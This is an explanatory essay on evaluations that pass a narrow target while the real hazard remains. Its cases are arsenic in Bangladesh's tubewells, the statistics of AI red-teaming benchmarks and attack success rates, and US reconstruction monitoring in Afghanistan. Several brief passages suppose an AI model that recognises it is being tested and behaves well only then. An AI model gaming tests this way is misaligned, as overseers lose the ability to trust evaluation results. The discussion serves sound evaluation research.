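# Evaluations that meet a narrow target while the underlying hazard remains

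## What it means to pass an evaluation and leave the hazard in place

An evaluation checks whether work achieved its intended result. Evaluators can rarely observe the whole of a danger, so they choose something smaller that they can observe and report success when they find it. Their report can be honest and accurate while the danger that prompted the work remains. This happens in military assessment, arms control, humanitarian relief and the safety testing of AI systems. One of the largest cases, and one of the easiest to follow, concerns drinking water in Bangladesh.

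### The tubewells of Bangladesh

Around 1970, many people in rural Bangladesh drank from ponds and other surface water, and the faecal bacteria in it killed many children. *Tubewells and arsenic in Bangladesh* (Caldwell, Caldwell and colleagues, 2002) cites records from Matlab, where researchers log every death. Diarrhoea caused 26% of all deaths there between 1966 and 1977, and 47% of deaths at ages one to four.

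The government, with help from UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, promoted tubewells as the remedy. A tubewell is a pipe about 5 cm across, usually sunk less than 200 metres into the ground and topped with a hand pump. It brings up groundwater, which has few germs because the soil has filtered most of them out. UNICEF's *Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh*, a briefing for journalists with figures to November 1999, puts the number of government-built tubewells at about 135,000 in 1972. Caldwell and colleagues report that by the early 1990s there were 2.5 million tubewells and 95% of rural Bangladeshis used them. Families paid for most of the later ones themselves, partly because a pump in the yard was convenient.

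In the 1970s testers routinely checked the water for bacteria, iron and chloride, according to Bull (2000), then executive director of UNICEF UK, in answer to a critical report in *The Independent*. They did not check for arsenic, because nobody in science or development work thought it necessary. Yet the written standard for good water already covered arsenic. The World Health Organization (WHO) had suggested a maximum for drinking water in 1958 and lowered it in 1963 to 50 micrograms per litre, which is also Bangladesh's legal limit.

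*Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000) traces the slow discovery of the poisoning. K.C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified the first skin lesions from arsenic in 1983, in patients from neighbouring West Bengal, India. By 1987, patients from Bangladesh had also been identified. In 1993 the Department of Public Health Engineering, the government body that had installed wells with UNICEF, confirmed arsenic in Bangladeshi tubewells. Yet UNICEF's 1997 country report still indicated that Bangladesh had passed its goal of giving 80% of the population access to "safe" drinking water by 2000.

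The British Geological Survey and the Bangladeshi government produced the first good national estimate of arsenic in well water. Kinniburgh and Smedley (2001), in *Arsenic contamination of groundwater in Bangladesh*, report on samples from 3,534 wells. Among wells shallower than 150 metres, 27% exceeded Bangladesh's limit of 50 micrograms per litre, and 46% exceeded the WHO guideline of 10. The country had between 6 and 11 million tubewells by then, which implied that 1.5 to 2.5 million exceeded the national limit. Kinniburgh and Smedley estimated that 35 million people were drinking water above the national limit (28 million by a second method) and 57 million were drinking water above the WHO guideline.

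A wider range, 35 to 77 million, appears often in the literature, but sources use it to describe different things. Smith and colleagues give it as the number of people *at risk* of drinking contaminated water. They put the population of the 42 affected districts at 76.9 million and warn that not all of these people drink from contaminated wells. *Arsenic in tube well water in Bangladesh* (Flanagan, Johnston and Zheng, 2012) gives the same range for people *chronically exposed*, which is a stronger claim.

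### The terms

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as arsenic in a well or bacteria in a pond. *Harm* is the damage itself. Smith and colleagues estimate, from studies in other countries, that one in ten people who drink water with 500 micrograms of arsenic per litre over many years may eventually die of cancers that it causes. *Risk* is how likely a hazard is to cause harm, combined with how bad the harm would be. A heavily contaminated well that nobody drinks from contains the same hazard as one in a family's courtyard, but poses far less risk. Arsenic typically takes about ten years to produce skin lesions and more than twenty to produce cancers, so an inspector who visited a village five years after its wells were drilled would probably have met nobody with symptoms.

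An evaluation's *target* is the specific result it checks for. The tubewell programme had two targets. Each well was supposed to give water without dangerous bacteria and with tolerable iron and chloride, and the country was supposed to bring 80% of its people within reach of a tubewell, a ring-well or a tap. A *metric* is the number or observation used to decide whether the work met the target. The metric was the bacterial test for a well and the share of people with access for the country. A *pass* is the evaluation's finding that the work met the target. An evaluation's *scope* is the objects, conditions and period it covers.

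Here, a *certificate* is any statement, formal or informal, that uses a pass to tell others that something is done or safe. For example, UNICEF's statement that 97% of the population had had access to safe water until the discovery of arsenic was a certificate. The agency then revised the figure to 80%.

The British Geological Survey tested Bangladeshi groundwater but did not look for arsenic, in a study that Brahic, reporting for the science news site SciDev.Net, dates to 1992. Binod Sutradhar, a villager with arsenic poisoning, sued the survey's parent body for negligence. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found his claim hopeless. According to the case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the judges pointed out that the survey's report named the elements it covered and did not state that the water was fit to drink. They wrote in *Sutradhar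 v Natural Environment Research Council* that the report "did not purport to be a certificate of the potability of drinking water".

*Poisoned Wells* (2005), a commentary on the earlier Court of Appeal ruling, gives a different account, in which the Bangladeshi authorities reasonably and foreseeably took the report to mean that the water was safe, and the researchers had not told them that the tests left out arsenic. The two accounts conflict over what a careful reader could have inferred from the list of elements. But both are consistent with a point that matters more for evaluation, which is that readers can treat a result as a safety certificate even when the scientists stay strictly within their scope.

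The later cases also draw on the difference between outputs and outcomes, and on the idea of a root cause. An *output* is what an activity delivers, such as a working pump. An *outcome* is what changes for the people or system concerned, such as a child not falling ill. *The Risk of Doing the Wrong Thing Perfectly* (2021), a report by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), found that agencies tracked outputs far more than outcomes. A *root cause* is the condition that keeps producing a harm and whose removal would stop it, though it is disputed whether there is ever just one. A plausible root cause of the diarrhoea is human waste reaching the water that people use. The tubewells gave people another source of water but did not stop that contamination. Caldwell and colleagues report that most ponds grew dirtier once people had switched to wells, because villagers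 no longer had much reason to protect the ponds.

### Four conditions

With these terms the failure can be stated exactly. It occurs when all of the following hold:

1. A hazard is the reason for the work.
2. A target narrower than the hazard stands in for it when somebody judges the work.
3. The work truly meets the target.
4. The hazard remains, at about its former level or in another form.

The tubewells clearly meet the first two. Whether they met their target depends somewhat on how strict it was. *Effects of Source- versus Household Contamination of Tubewell Water on Child Diarrhea* cites studies that found signs of faecal contamination in up to 65% of Bangladeshi tubewells, though typically at low levels. Many wells would therefore have failed a test for germ-free water, but most would have passed a test for water much cleaner than a pond's, which is closer to what the programme needed.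 The national access target is simpler to judge, since the country did have the pumps.

The condition that the hazard remains is the contentious one. Someone could fairly object that the wells replaced one hazard, germs, with another, arsenic. The arsenic is natural, and Kinniburgh and Smedley believe it passed from the sediment into the groundwater thousands of years ago, but people were exposed to it only because of the pumps.

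Whether the tubewells removed the original hazard depends on how one describes it. If the hazard was germs in drinking water, the wells removed most of it, and arsenic is a side effect. If it was whatever gave children diarrhoea, the evidence for the wells is weaker than their reputation suggests. Several studies from the 1970s compared people who drank from tubewells with people who drank surface water and found little or no difference in cholera or other diarrhoea. Caldwell and colleagues suggest this was because families still used surface water to bathe, prepare food and wash utensils.

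Infant deaths from diarrhoea did fall, from up to 36 per 1,000 live births in the 1970s to a later figure of 13 given in *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* (2011). Bull credits the wells together with better sanitation. The 2011 paper expresses doubt that the wells explain much of the fall and points to several causes, above all oral rehydration salts, a cheap treatment for the fluid loss that makes diarrhoea deadly. *Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh* (2026) attributes part of the decline in childhood diarrhoea to the shift to groundwater. The early comparisons are the most direct evidence on what the first wells did, and they count against a large effect, but they cannot show what effect wells had later, when almost every yard had a pump.

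A third way to describe the hazard is as drinking water that makes people ill. By that description, the hazard remained, in another form, for tens of millions of people.

The two descriptions lead to different conclusions about the target. If a new hazard replaced the old one, the target was adequate for the hazard it covered, and the lesson is to check remedies for side effects. We could then also weigh the lives the wells saved against the lives arsenic will take, and the programme might have had a net benefit. If the old hazard remained in another form, the target was too narrow from the start, and the wells would have kept passing the same tests indefinitely. In that case, the claim that the water was safe was false, however many lives the wells saved.

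However, anyone can make a success look like a failure by describing the hazard broadly enough, for example by faulting the wells for not preventing malaria. A reasonable rule is to define the hazard as the people who commissioned and certified the work described it. The public message in Bangladesh was about *safe* water, and families drank the water because of that message. Under this rule, arsenic counts as the same hazard in another form, and the tubewells meet all four conditions. Under the narrow description, they are a borderline case, closer to a harmful side effect.

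### Failures that look similar

Evaluations can fail in other ways that may look much the same from the outside, in that someone has announced success while people are in danger, but the remedies differ. In the later arsenic campaign, crews painted safe wells green and unsafe ones red. If a tester painted a pump green without drawing any water, the result would be *falsified*, and the remedy would be supervision and honest staff.

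A faulty instrument can mislead an honest tester. UNICEF's briefing describes the field kit then in use as relatively reliable below 20 micrograms per litre and above 100, but states that no kit on the market could measure accurately at 50, the legal limit. A well at 70 might have been marked green, meaning safe. A correct measurement would have shown that such a well missed the target. By contrast, more accurate bacterial tests in the 1970s would not have detected arsenic.

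A *missed target* produces no pass that could mislead anyone. Prothom Alo's *14pc tube wells in Bangladesh contain excessive arsenic* recalls that the alliance that won the 2008 election had promised safe drinking water for everyone by 2011. When the government tested 5.43 million wells in 2021 and 2022, 13.9% exceeded the national arsenic limit, so anyone with the figures could see that the promise had failed on its own terms.

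A hazard can also return after a test has correctly found it absent. Many households left a high-arsenic well for a neighbour's low-arsenic one. *Deep Tubewell Use* explains that shallow low-arsenic wells may carry more faecal contamination, because the same ground that keeps arsenic low can let dirty water through quickly. The 2011 paper on arsenic mitigation links the effort to a rise in diarrhoeal disease. For a family whose old well had arsenic but no germs, a finding of "no germs" was true at the time, but the family needed a repeat test after switching wells.

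### A hazard that remains and a hazard nobody has checked

The claim that a hazard remains needs evidence, and it differs from the claim that nobody knows whether it remains. *Recommendations based on 12 years of arsenic mitigation* (van Geen, 2014), which summarizes a research programme in Araihazar, a district near Dhaka, gives examples of both. Among households that knew their well was high in arsenic, the hazard remained for the 65% that still drank and cooked with its water, in many cases with a low-arsenic well within walking distance. The status of 57% of the wells was unknown because owners had kept installing new ones for ten years after the last round of tests.

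A count of failures should not include untested wells, but they should not be presumed safe either. Kinniburgh and Smedley found so much variation between wells that, in an affected village, results from neighbouring wells are a poor guide. Recently installed wells can also be unsafe. Human Rights Watch analysed about 125,000 government water points installed from 2006 to 2012, long after the danger was common knowledge, and found that about 5% exceeded the national limit.

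The two situations also call for different spending. A well of unknown status needs only a test at first, which cost about $2.20 in van Geen's budget, compared with $100 to $300 for a new well. Households that already knew their result needed another water source, or a reason to walk to one.

The distinction also applies to the past. Through the 1970s and 1980s the wells met all four conditions, so the failure existed before anyone had the evidence to report it. In 1980 an honest evaluator could have written only that the tests did not cover arsenic.

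### Three ways a target can be too narrow

A target may measure the work done rather than its effect. The national goal of 80% access counted everyone within reach of a pump, including people whose pump drew contaminated groundwater.

An evaluation may cover only part of the hazard. The routine tests on wells checked for bacteria, iron and chloride, so a well could pass them all at any concentration of arsenic.

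An evaluation may also test something under conditions that differ from those in which people use it. For example, a sample taken at a well's pump measures the water only at that point. Families then carry the water home and keep it in containers. According to *Impact of tubewell access and tubewell depth on childhood diarrhea in Matlab*, households with poorer access to a well may store water for longer, which gives germs more chance to get in before a child drinks it.

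## How much a pass says about the hazard

Bangladesh's tubewells were about as likely to pass the routine tests with arsenic as without it, so a pass was no evidence about arsenic. A pass is evidence that a hazard is absent only if the test would probably have failed had the hazard been present. Probability theory can be used to measure the strength of that evidence.

### The likelihood ratio of a pass

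The *likelihood ratio of a pass* is the probability of a pass if the hazard is present, divided by the probability of a pass if it is absent. If the ratio is 1, a pass is no evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly a pass indicates that the hazard is absent.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how to use the ratio. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The rule is then:

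odds after the pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio of the pass

For example, 27% of shallow wells in the national survey of Bangladesh exceeded the country's arsenic limit, so the odds that a randomly chosen shallow well exceeds it are 0.37. Suppose a field kit passes 10% of the wells above the limit and 95% of the wells below it (both rates are invented). The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.10/0.95, or 0.105, so a pass cuts the odds to 0.039, a probability of just under 4%. A bacterial test has a ratio of about 1 for arsenic, so a pass leaves the probability at about 27%. The ratio might be slightly above 1, since low-arsenic wells may carry more germs.

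The starting odds also matter. In a village where 90% of the wells exceed the limit, a well that passes the same kit still has about a 49% probability of exceeding it. The pass is as strong a piece of evidence as before, but it is not enough to justify drinking the water.

### Severe testing

Some philosophers and statisticians prefer to judge a test without assigning starting odds. In *Severe Testing*, Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two requirements for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, which is what passing means, and there must be a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo calls this probability the *severity* with which the claim has passed. For the claim that a hazard is absent, severity is one minus the probability of a pass when the hazard is present.

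In a 2014 blog post, *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science*, she applies the idea to the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Workers on the rig used pressure tests to check for leaking gas. If they kept lowering the pressure until the well passed, she argues, the pass was poor evidence of safety. Suppose passing readings would occur 80% of the time even with a dangerous build-up of pressure. The claim of safety would then have passed with a severity of only 0.2.

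A method can also make a pass almost certain before anyone collects the data. Mayo's 2018 book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, describes clinical trials at Duke University in which a statistical model was meant to predict which chemotherapy would suit each patient. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the test data separate from the data used to build the model, its predictions were no better than chance. The Duke data were manipulated, but an honest evaluator who discards awkward cases for seemingly good reasons weakens the test in the same way.

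Mayo does not accept that a likelihood ratio can replace severity, partly because the ratio depends only on the data in hand and ignores how the tester got them. A Bayesian could reply that the evidence from the rig was "a pass after repeated attempts", which has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This reply seems logically right to me, but it helps only if somebody reports the attempts.

Her other objection is that a ratio compares two hypotheses, and both may be false. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black. It therefore favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite factor, although it has hardly tested the 90% figure. The objection matters for safety evaluations because someone has to choose which levels of hazard to compare. A sensible response is to calculate the ratio, or the severity, for several levels.

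### Construct validity

A test can be severe for a narrow claim but useless for a broader one. The bacterial test was quite a good check of whether the water had few bacteria, but a poor check of whether it was safe. Psychologists have long studied the gap between such claims because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from scores.

A *construct* is an attribute that a test is supposed to reflect, such as proneness to anxiety, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures that attribute. In their classic paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. To find out which, a researcher has to derive predictions on which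 the two interpretations differ. If scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws behind such predictions a *nomological network*.

Coaching pupils for a test is another way to check what it measures. The test may well measure intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor measure if only the scores rise. The same check applies when developers have trained an AI model on questions like those in a safety test.

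Cronbach and Meehl conclude that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." So asking whether a bacterial test is valid makes little sense until someone states what they want to infer from it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that psychologists widely adopted the term "construct validity" but did less of the validation work, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is still unknown.

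Two recent papers apply these ideas to software. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) combines construct validity with severe testing. It treats "this algorithm predicts the intended construct" as a hypothesis, and sets a test that an algorithm tracking something else would probably fail. The second paper concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates the inferences that lead from a benchmark score to a claim about use. In its example, a firm wants an AI system to draft memos. To infer that the system would do well on further questions of the benchmark's kind, an evaluator should hold back whole families of questions. To infer that it would draft good memos for the firm, the evaluator needs a sample of the firm's own requests. Evidence for one inference does not establish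 the other.

### What a clean result can show

Developers of AI models commonly check for dangerous behaviour by *red-teaming*, which means trying to provoke it, often with a list of several hundred harmful requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint, Kaur (2026) works out how much finding no harmful responses should change anyone's mind. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, because the main result is a special case of one that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. The paper's contribution is to apply that result to current tests.

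Kaur sets three conditions for inferring safety in use from behaviour in a test:

1. *Statistical sufficiency*: there are enough trials to tell a real difference from chance.
2. *Distributional validity*: the test inputs represent the inputs the model will meet in use.
3. *Structural generalization*: good behaviour extends beyond the particular test items, so that a pass reflects a safety property and not merely practice at passing.

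The last is close to construct validity. The formula below deals only with statistical sufficiency.

Suppose that a model gives harmful responses either at an elevated rate *p*₁ or at an acceptable rate *p*₀. If each prompt is an independent trial, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore:

[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used suite, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to any of them. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, the formula gives a ratio of 0.77, so someone who was 10% confident that the model had the elevated rate should still be about 8% confident. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and confidence falls from 10% to below 1%. The results differ, even though the acceptable rate is half the elevated one in both cases, because at a rate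 of 0.1% a run of 520 prompts would produce only about 0.5 harmful responses on average, so seeing none is unsurprising.

Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]

When harm is rare and the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, this comes to roughly −2 ln τ / *p*₁. Making the harm ten times rarer therefore makes the test about ten times longer. Kaur gives these figures:

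| Likelihood ratio wanted | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 0.1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a regulator starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, the ratio has to reach 0.01. That takes 915 prompts for a harm at 1% and about 92,000 for a harm at 0.01%.

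So a modest benchmark is enough to certify that a common harm is absent for the kind of prompt it contains, but not that a very rare harm is. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, no clean result can halve the odds of an elevated rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur assumes this limit is what is feasible. A developer with automated tests might exceed it, though a million independent prompts would be hard to write. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, and nobody has good measurements of those rates.

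A clean result still supports an upper bound on the rate of harmful responses. Zero harmful responses in 520 prompts shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This also partly answers Mayo's objection about choosing two hypotheses, because the bound does not depend on a rival rate. In her terms, the claim that the rate is below 1% passes with a severity above 0.99, but the claim that it is below 0.1% passes with only about 0.41.

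One of Kaur's more surprising findings is that, above a certain harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. When comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5% with 520 prompts, it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is correct, but it does not mean that a clean result would outweigh evidence of danger, because a single failure here is also evidence for the lower rate, only weaker. The higher rate would produce about five failures, and the lower one between two and three.

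### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur then applies the formulas to eight published suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. A model with a harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result on seven of the eight. At a rate of 0.1%, it would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 12% of the time on the largest suite. At 0.001%, halving the odds of a clean result would take about 66 times as many prompts as the largest suite contains.

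Comparing two models' rates of harm is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. If one model produces harm at a rate of 1% and another at 0.5%, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit uses only the number of items in each suite, so it does not assess the suites' quality. The harm rates are assumptions based on published estimates. Two of the eight suites do not measure harmful responses to harmful requests. XSTest counts refusals of harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight to support the same kind of claim.

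To test distributional validity, Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Most real queries are innocent, though, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send. The comparison can't show whether they do, even with more prompts from the same source.

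### Small samples and tests that cannot discriminate

When a pass is weak evidence because the sample was small, running more trials fixes the problem. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies an auditor who checks a fixed number of claims drawn at random from a larger set and passes the set if the evidence supports all of them. If a set has ten claims, one of them false, and the auditor checks five, the set passes half the time. If it has eighty claims, one of them false, and the auditor still checks five, it passes 94% of the time. Someone who starts with even odds that a set is reliable should raise that probability to 67% after a ten-claim set passes, but only to 52% after an eighty-claim set does. An auditor who checked all eighty claims would find the false one.

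But suppose that the auditor cannot recognize the false claim as false. Checking all eighty then achieves nothing, because a bad set passes as often as a good one. Kaur's general formula covers this case. Write *q*₁ for the chance that one trial reveals harm if the system is hazardous, and *q*₀ for the chance that it does so if the system is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is:

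[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

If *q*₁ equals *q*₀, the fraction is 1, and 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is still 1. Bangladesh could have run the bacterial test on every well every week without learning anything about arsenic. Similarly, repeating a test shows nothing about how an AI model behaves outside tests if the model always recognizes the test and behaves well when it does.

The two problems are easy to confuse because the ratio can be close to 1 in both. At rates of 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 0.9995 for a single prompt but falls below 0.01 over 10,000 independent prompts. If the ratio were exactly 1, more prompts would not change it, and the evaluator would need a different test.

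A test that discriminates well between hazardous and acceptable models can replace many trials. Suppose, using invented rates, that a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of hazardous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio of hazardous to acceptable is 1/9. If hazardous models instead failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reach the same ratio. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would give a ratio of only 0.67, even though its success rate against hazardous models is the same. An evaluator therefore has to know the success rates against both hazardous and acceptable models.

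Estimating *q*₁ requires a system known to have the hazard, and exercises in which someone deliberately plants the hazard are meant to provide one. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

### Where the independence assumption fails

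Multiplying the ratio *n* times is valid only if the trials are independent. Benchmarks often include many variations on one prompt template. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so the others add little information.

Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would then reduce a 10% belief to about 5% instead of below 1%. This calculation is rough because the correction is approximate and I took the family size and correlation from Kaur's illustration instead of measuring them in AdvBench.

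Counting each message as a separate trial causes a similar error. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting the attack again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed.

It can be unclear whether an evaluation result counts prompts or responses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in an early model card that 4 of 328 prompts given to Claude 2 had produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the 4 is a count of prompts. These figures imply that the share of such prompts is between about 0.3% and 3.1%, but they are not enough to calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters because users receive individual responses.

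Independence would fail most seriously if a model recognized that it was being tested and adopted a single policy for the whole session. Every response would then depend on that one decision, so a thousand clean responses might provide little more evidence than one. Kaur acknowledges this possibility and argues that it further limits what a clean result can show.

### Comparing attack success rates

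Evaluators often summarize red-teaming with an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack got the model to comply. They treat a low rate as a sign that a model is safe, and a lower rate than another model's as a sign that it is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons are unsound. For a comparison to be meaningful, they argue, the rates must estimate comparable quantities and be valid measurements of them. Their criticism does not apply to red-teaming that only looks for an example of bad behaviour, since one genuine example proves that the behaviour is possible.

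Success rates often measure different things because evaluators allow different numbers of attempts. One published study compared two ways of attacking Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first rate counted the best of 392 attempts at each request, while the second counted a single response. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The researchers also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, undisguised, to a version of Llama 2 fifty times with the model's randomness set high. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best specialized attack in the study the requests came from had scored 88%, though with a different method of judging success.

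The number of attempts matters when interpreting a pass, as well as when comparing attacks. A model that complies with a request 1% of the time will almost always pass a test with one attempt, even though a user who keeps trying will almost always get it to comply eventually.

The requests may be poor measures of harm. Among the 160, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten requests meant to test OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that complying with only one would clearly break those rules. A model can look dangerous on such a list because it answers harmless questions, and a developer could improve the model's score by making it refuse them.

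Errors in judging the responses can distort the rate even when the requests are good. The judge is often another AI model. If it correctly flags a share *t* of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the expected success rate is:

*t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses, but one system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. These scores would result if, for example, the judge flagged 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless responses from one system, and 76% and 16% from the other. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not expose the problem.

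A judge that misses harm also weakens a clean result. Suppose it misses half of the harmful responses and never flags a harmless one. True harm rates of 1% and 0.5% would then look like 0.5% and 0.25%. A clean result on 520 independent prompts would lower a 10% belief in the higher rate to about 3%, compared with below 1% for a perfect judge. More prompts would compensate for these misses, but not if the judge missed every instance of one kind of harm, because a model could then produce that harm at any rate and still pass.

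## Work done and effect achieved in military assessment

US joint doctrine, the guidance that the American armed services share, distinguishes between finishing a task and changing a situation. A *measure of performance* tracks whether a force completed its task. A *measure of effectiveness* tracks whether conditions among the enemy or the population moved towards the commander's objective, which usually means comparing observations over time. Officers often shorten the two to the questions "Are we doing things right?" and "Are we doing the right things?" For example, an aircrew can hit every building on its list without ending the weapons programme inside them.

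Measures of performance correspond roughly to outputs, and measures of effectiveness to outcomes. Performance is usually easier to measure because a force can inspect its own work. To measure effectiveness, it has to find out what has changed among people who may be hiding, frightened or hostile.

### Electricity for Kandahar

In 2011 Congress created the Afghanistan Infrastructure Fund and eventually gave it nearly $1 billion, most of which went to electricity. The fund was meant to help defeat the Taliban insurgency against the Afghan government. One of its projects paid for fuel and technical support for diesel power plants in the city of Kandahar until other power sources became available.

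SIGAR, the inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, sets out the military's reasoning. Reliable power would help the local economy, a better economy would give people more confidence in their government, and people with more confidence would be less likely to back the Taliban. An evaluator could check each step, for example like this:

| Step | Possible check | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
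| The plants receive fuel and support | Deliveries, engineers on site | Performance |
| The city has reliable power | Hours of supply per day | Effect on electricity |
| The economy grows | Jobs, incomes | Effect on development |
| Residents trust the government more | Opinion surveys | Effect on politics |
| Fewer people support the Taliban | Surveys, attacks, recruitment | Effect on the war |

Which of these checks measures effectiveness depends on the objective. Hours of electricity would be enough if the aim was a better power supply, but would cover only an early step if the aim was to weaken the Taliban. The officials who asked Congress for the fund mentioned both counterinsurgency and economic development. But General David Petraeus, then commander of the coalition forces, told the Senate in 2011 that the projects were not economic development and directly helped his troops succeed.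 The Defense Department's budget requests for the next three fiscal years also gave counterinsurgency as the purpose. By its sponsors' description, the hazard the fund was meant to address was the insurgency.

The US Army Corps of Engineers inspected the fund's construction projects to make sure builders met the required standard. SIGAR found that no agency had developed metrics for the projects' effect on the insurgency, even though the 2011 campaign plan listed some usable ones, such as the share of Afghans in an area who approved of the government. In 2015, military officials told SIGAR that judging this effect was an "intuitive process". They then repeated the original argument for funding the project, that electricity in Kandahar would lead to stability. SIGAR objected that this reasoning was circular and ignored other possibilities, such as people enjoying the electricity but still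 refusing to support a corrupt government.

Builders would probably have finished the same substations whether or not anyone in Kandahar changed their mind about the Taliban. A passed inspection was therefore about as likely if the insurgency persisted as if it had faded, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio may have been slightly below 1, since insurgents can stop construction by attacking the site.

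### Doing the wrong thing perfectly

The infrastructure fund is one case in a much broader SIGAR review from July 2021, which covered how the Defense Department, the State Department and USAID, the US aid agency, had monitored and evaluated reconstruction contracts in Afghanistan since 2001. Congress had appropriated more than $144 billion for reconstruction by then, and a large share had gone to companies and charities through contracts and grants. The reviewers drew on SIGAR's audits, the work of other oversight bodies and academics, and interviews with current and former officials. They examined groups of contracts as well as individual ones, because a set of well-run projects can still have no overall effect.

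The three agencies assumed that good work would lead to good results, so their evaluators mostly checked outputs. SIGAR calls the risk in this approach "doing the wrong thing perfectly", because a project that delivered what its contract required and met its performance targets would generally count as a success, whether or not it advanced the goals behind it.

One of its examples is a USAID project called IDEA-NEW, which aimed to reduce opium poppy growing. Partway through, the project dropped the indicators that directly concerned poppy growing. It could then have met every remaining target without anyone learning whether farmers had planted fewer poppies.

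Another programme trained people in the justice system to increase Afghans' confidence in the formal courts. Widespread corruption and politicians' willingness to reform largely determined whether it succeeded, and the programme controlled neither. SIGAR argues that evaluators in such situations tend to look for signs of progress and therefore rate a programme as more successful than it is.

SIGAR's example from education is a different kind of failure, mainly one of bad measurement. Agencies claimed success based on exaggerated school enrolment figures, when actual attendance was probably far lower. A correct count might have shown that the agencies had missed their target. But it would not have shown whether the children learned anything, or whether schooling made the country more stable, which was the political reason for much of the spending.

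Some officials used a measure even further from the hazard than outputs: the *burn rate*, or how fast an agency spends its money. During the surge of 2009 to 2012, when the United States sent many more troops and much more aid to Afghanistan, officials in Washington came to treat the burn rate as an important sign that USAID's mission there was making progress. A former senior USAID official told SIGAR that pressure to spend led organisations to choose subcontractors who should never have received the money. A high burn rate could therefore accompany worse projects.

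The Commander's Emergency Response Program let military officers pay quickly for local projects, from roads to farming, in the hope of reducing violence. Some of its later guidance treated it partly as an economic stimulus. By that standard, almost any project would succeed whether or not it reduced violence, because it put cash into the economy. Petraeus later said the coalition had spent faster than it otherwise would have because it had a tight timetable for withdrawal.

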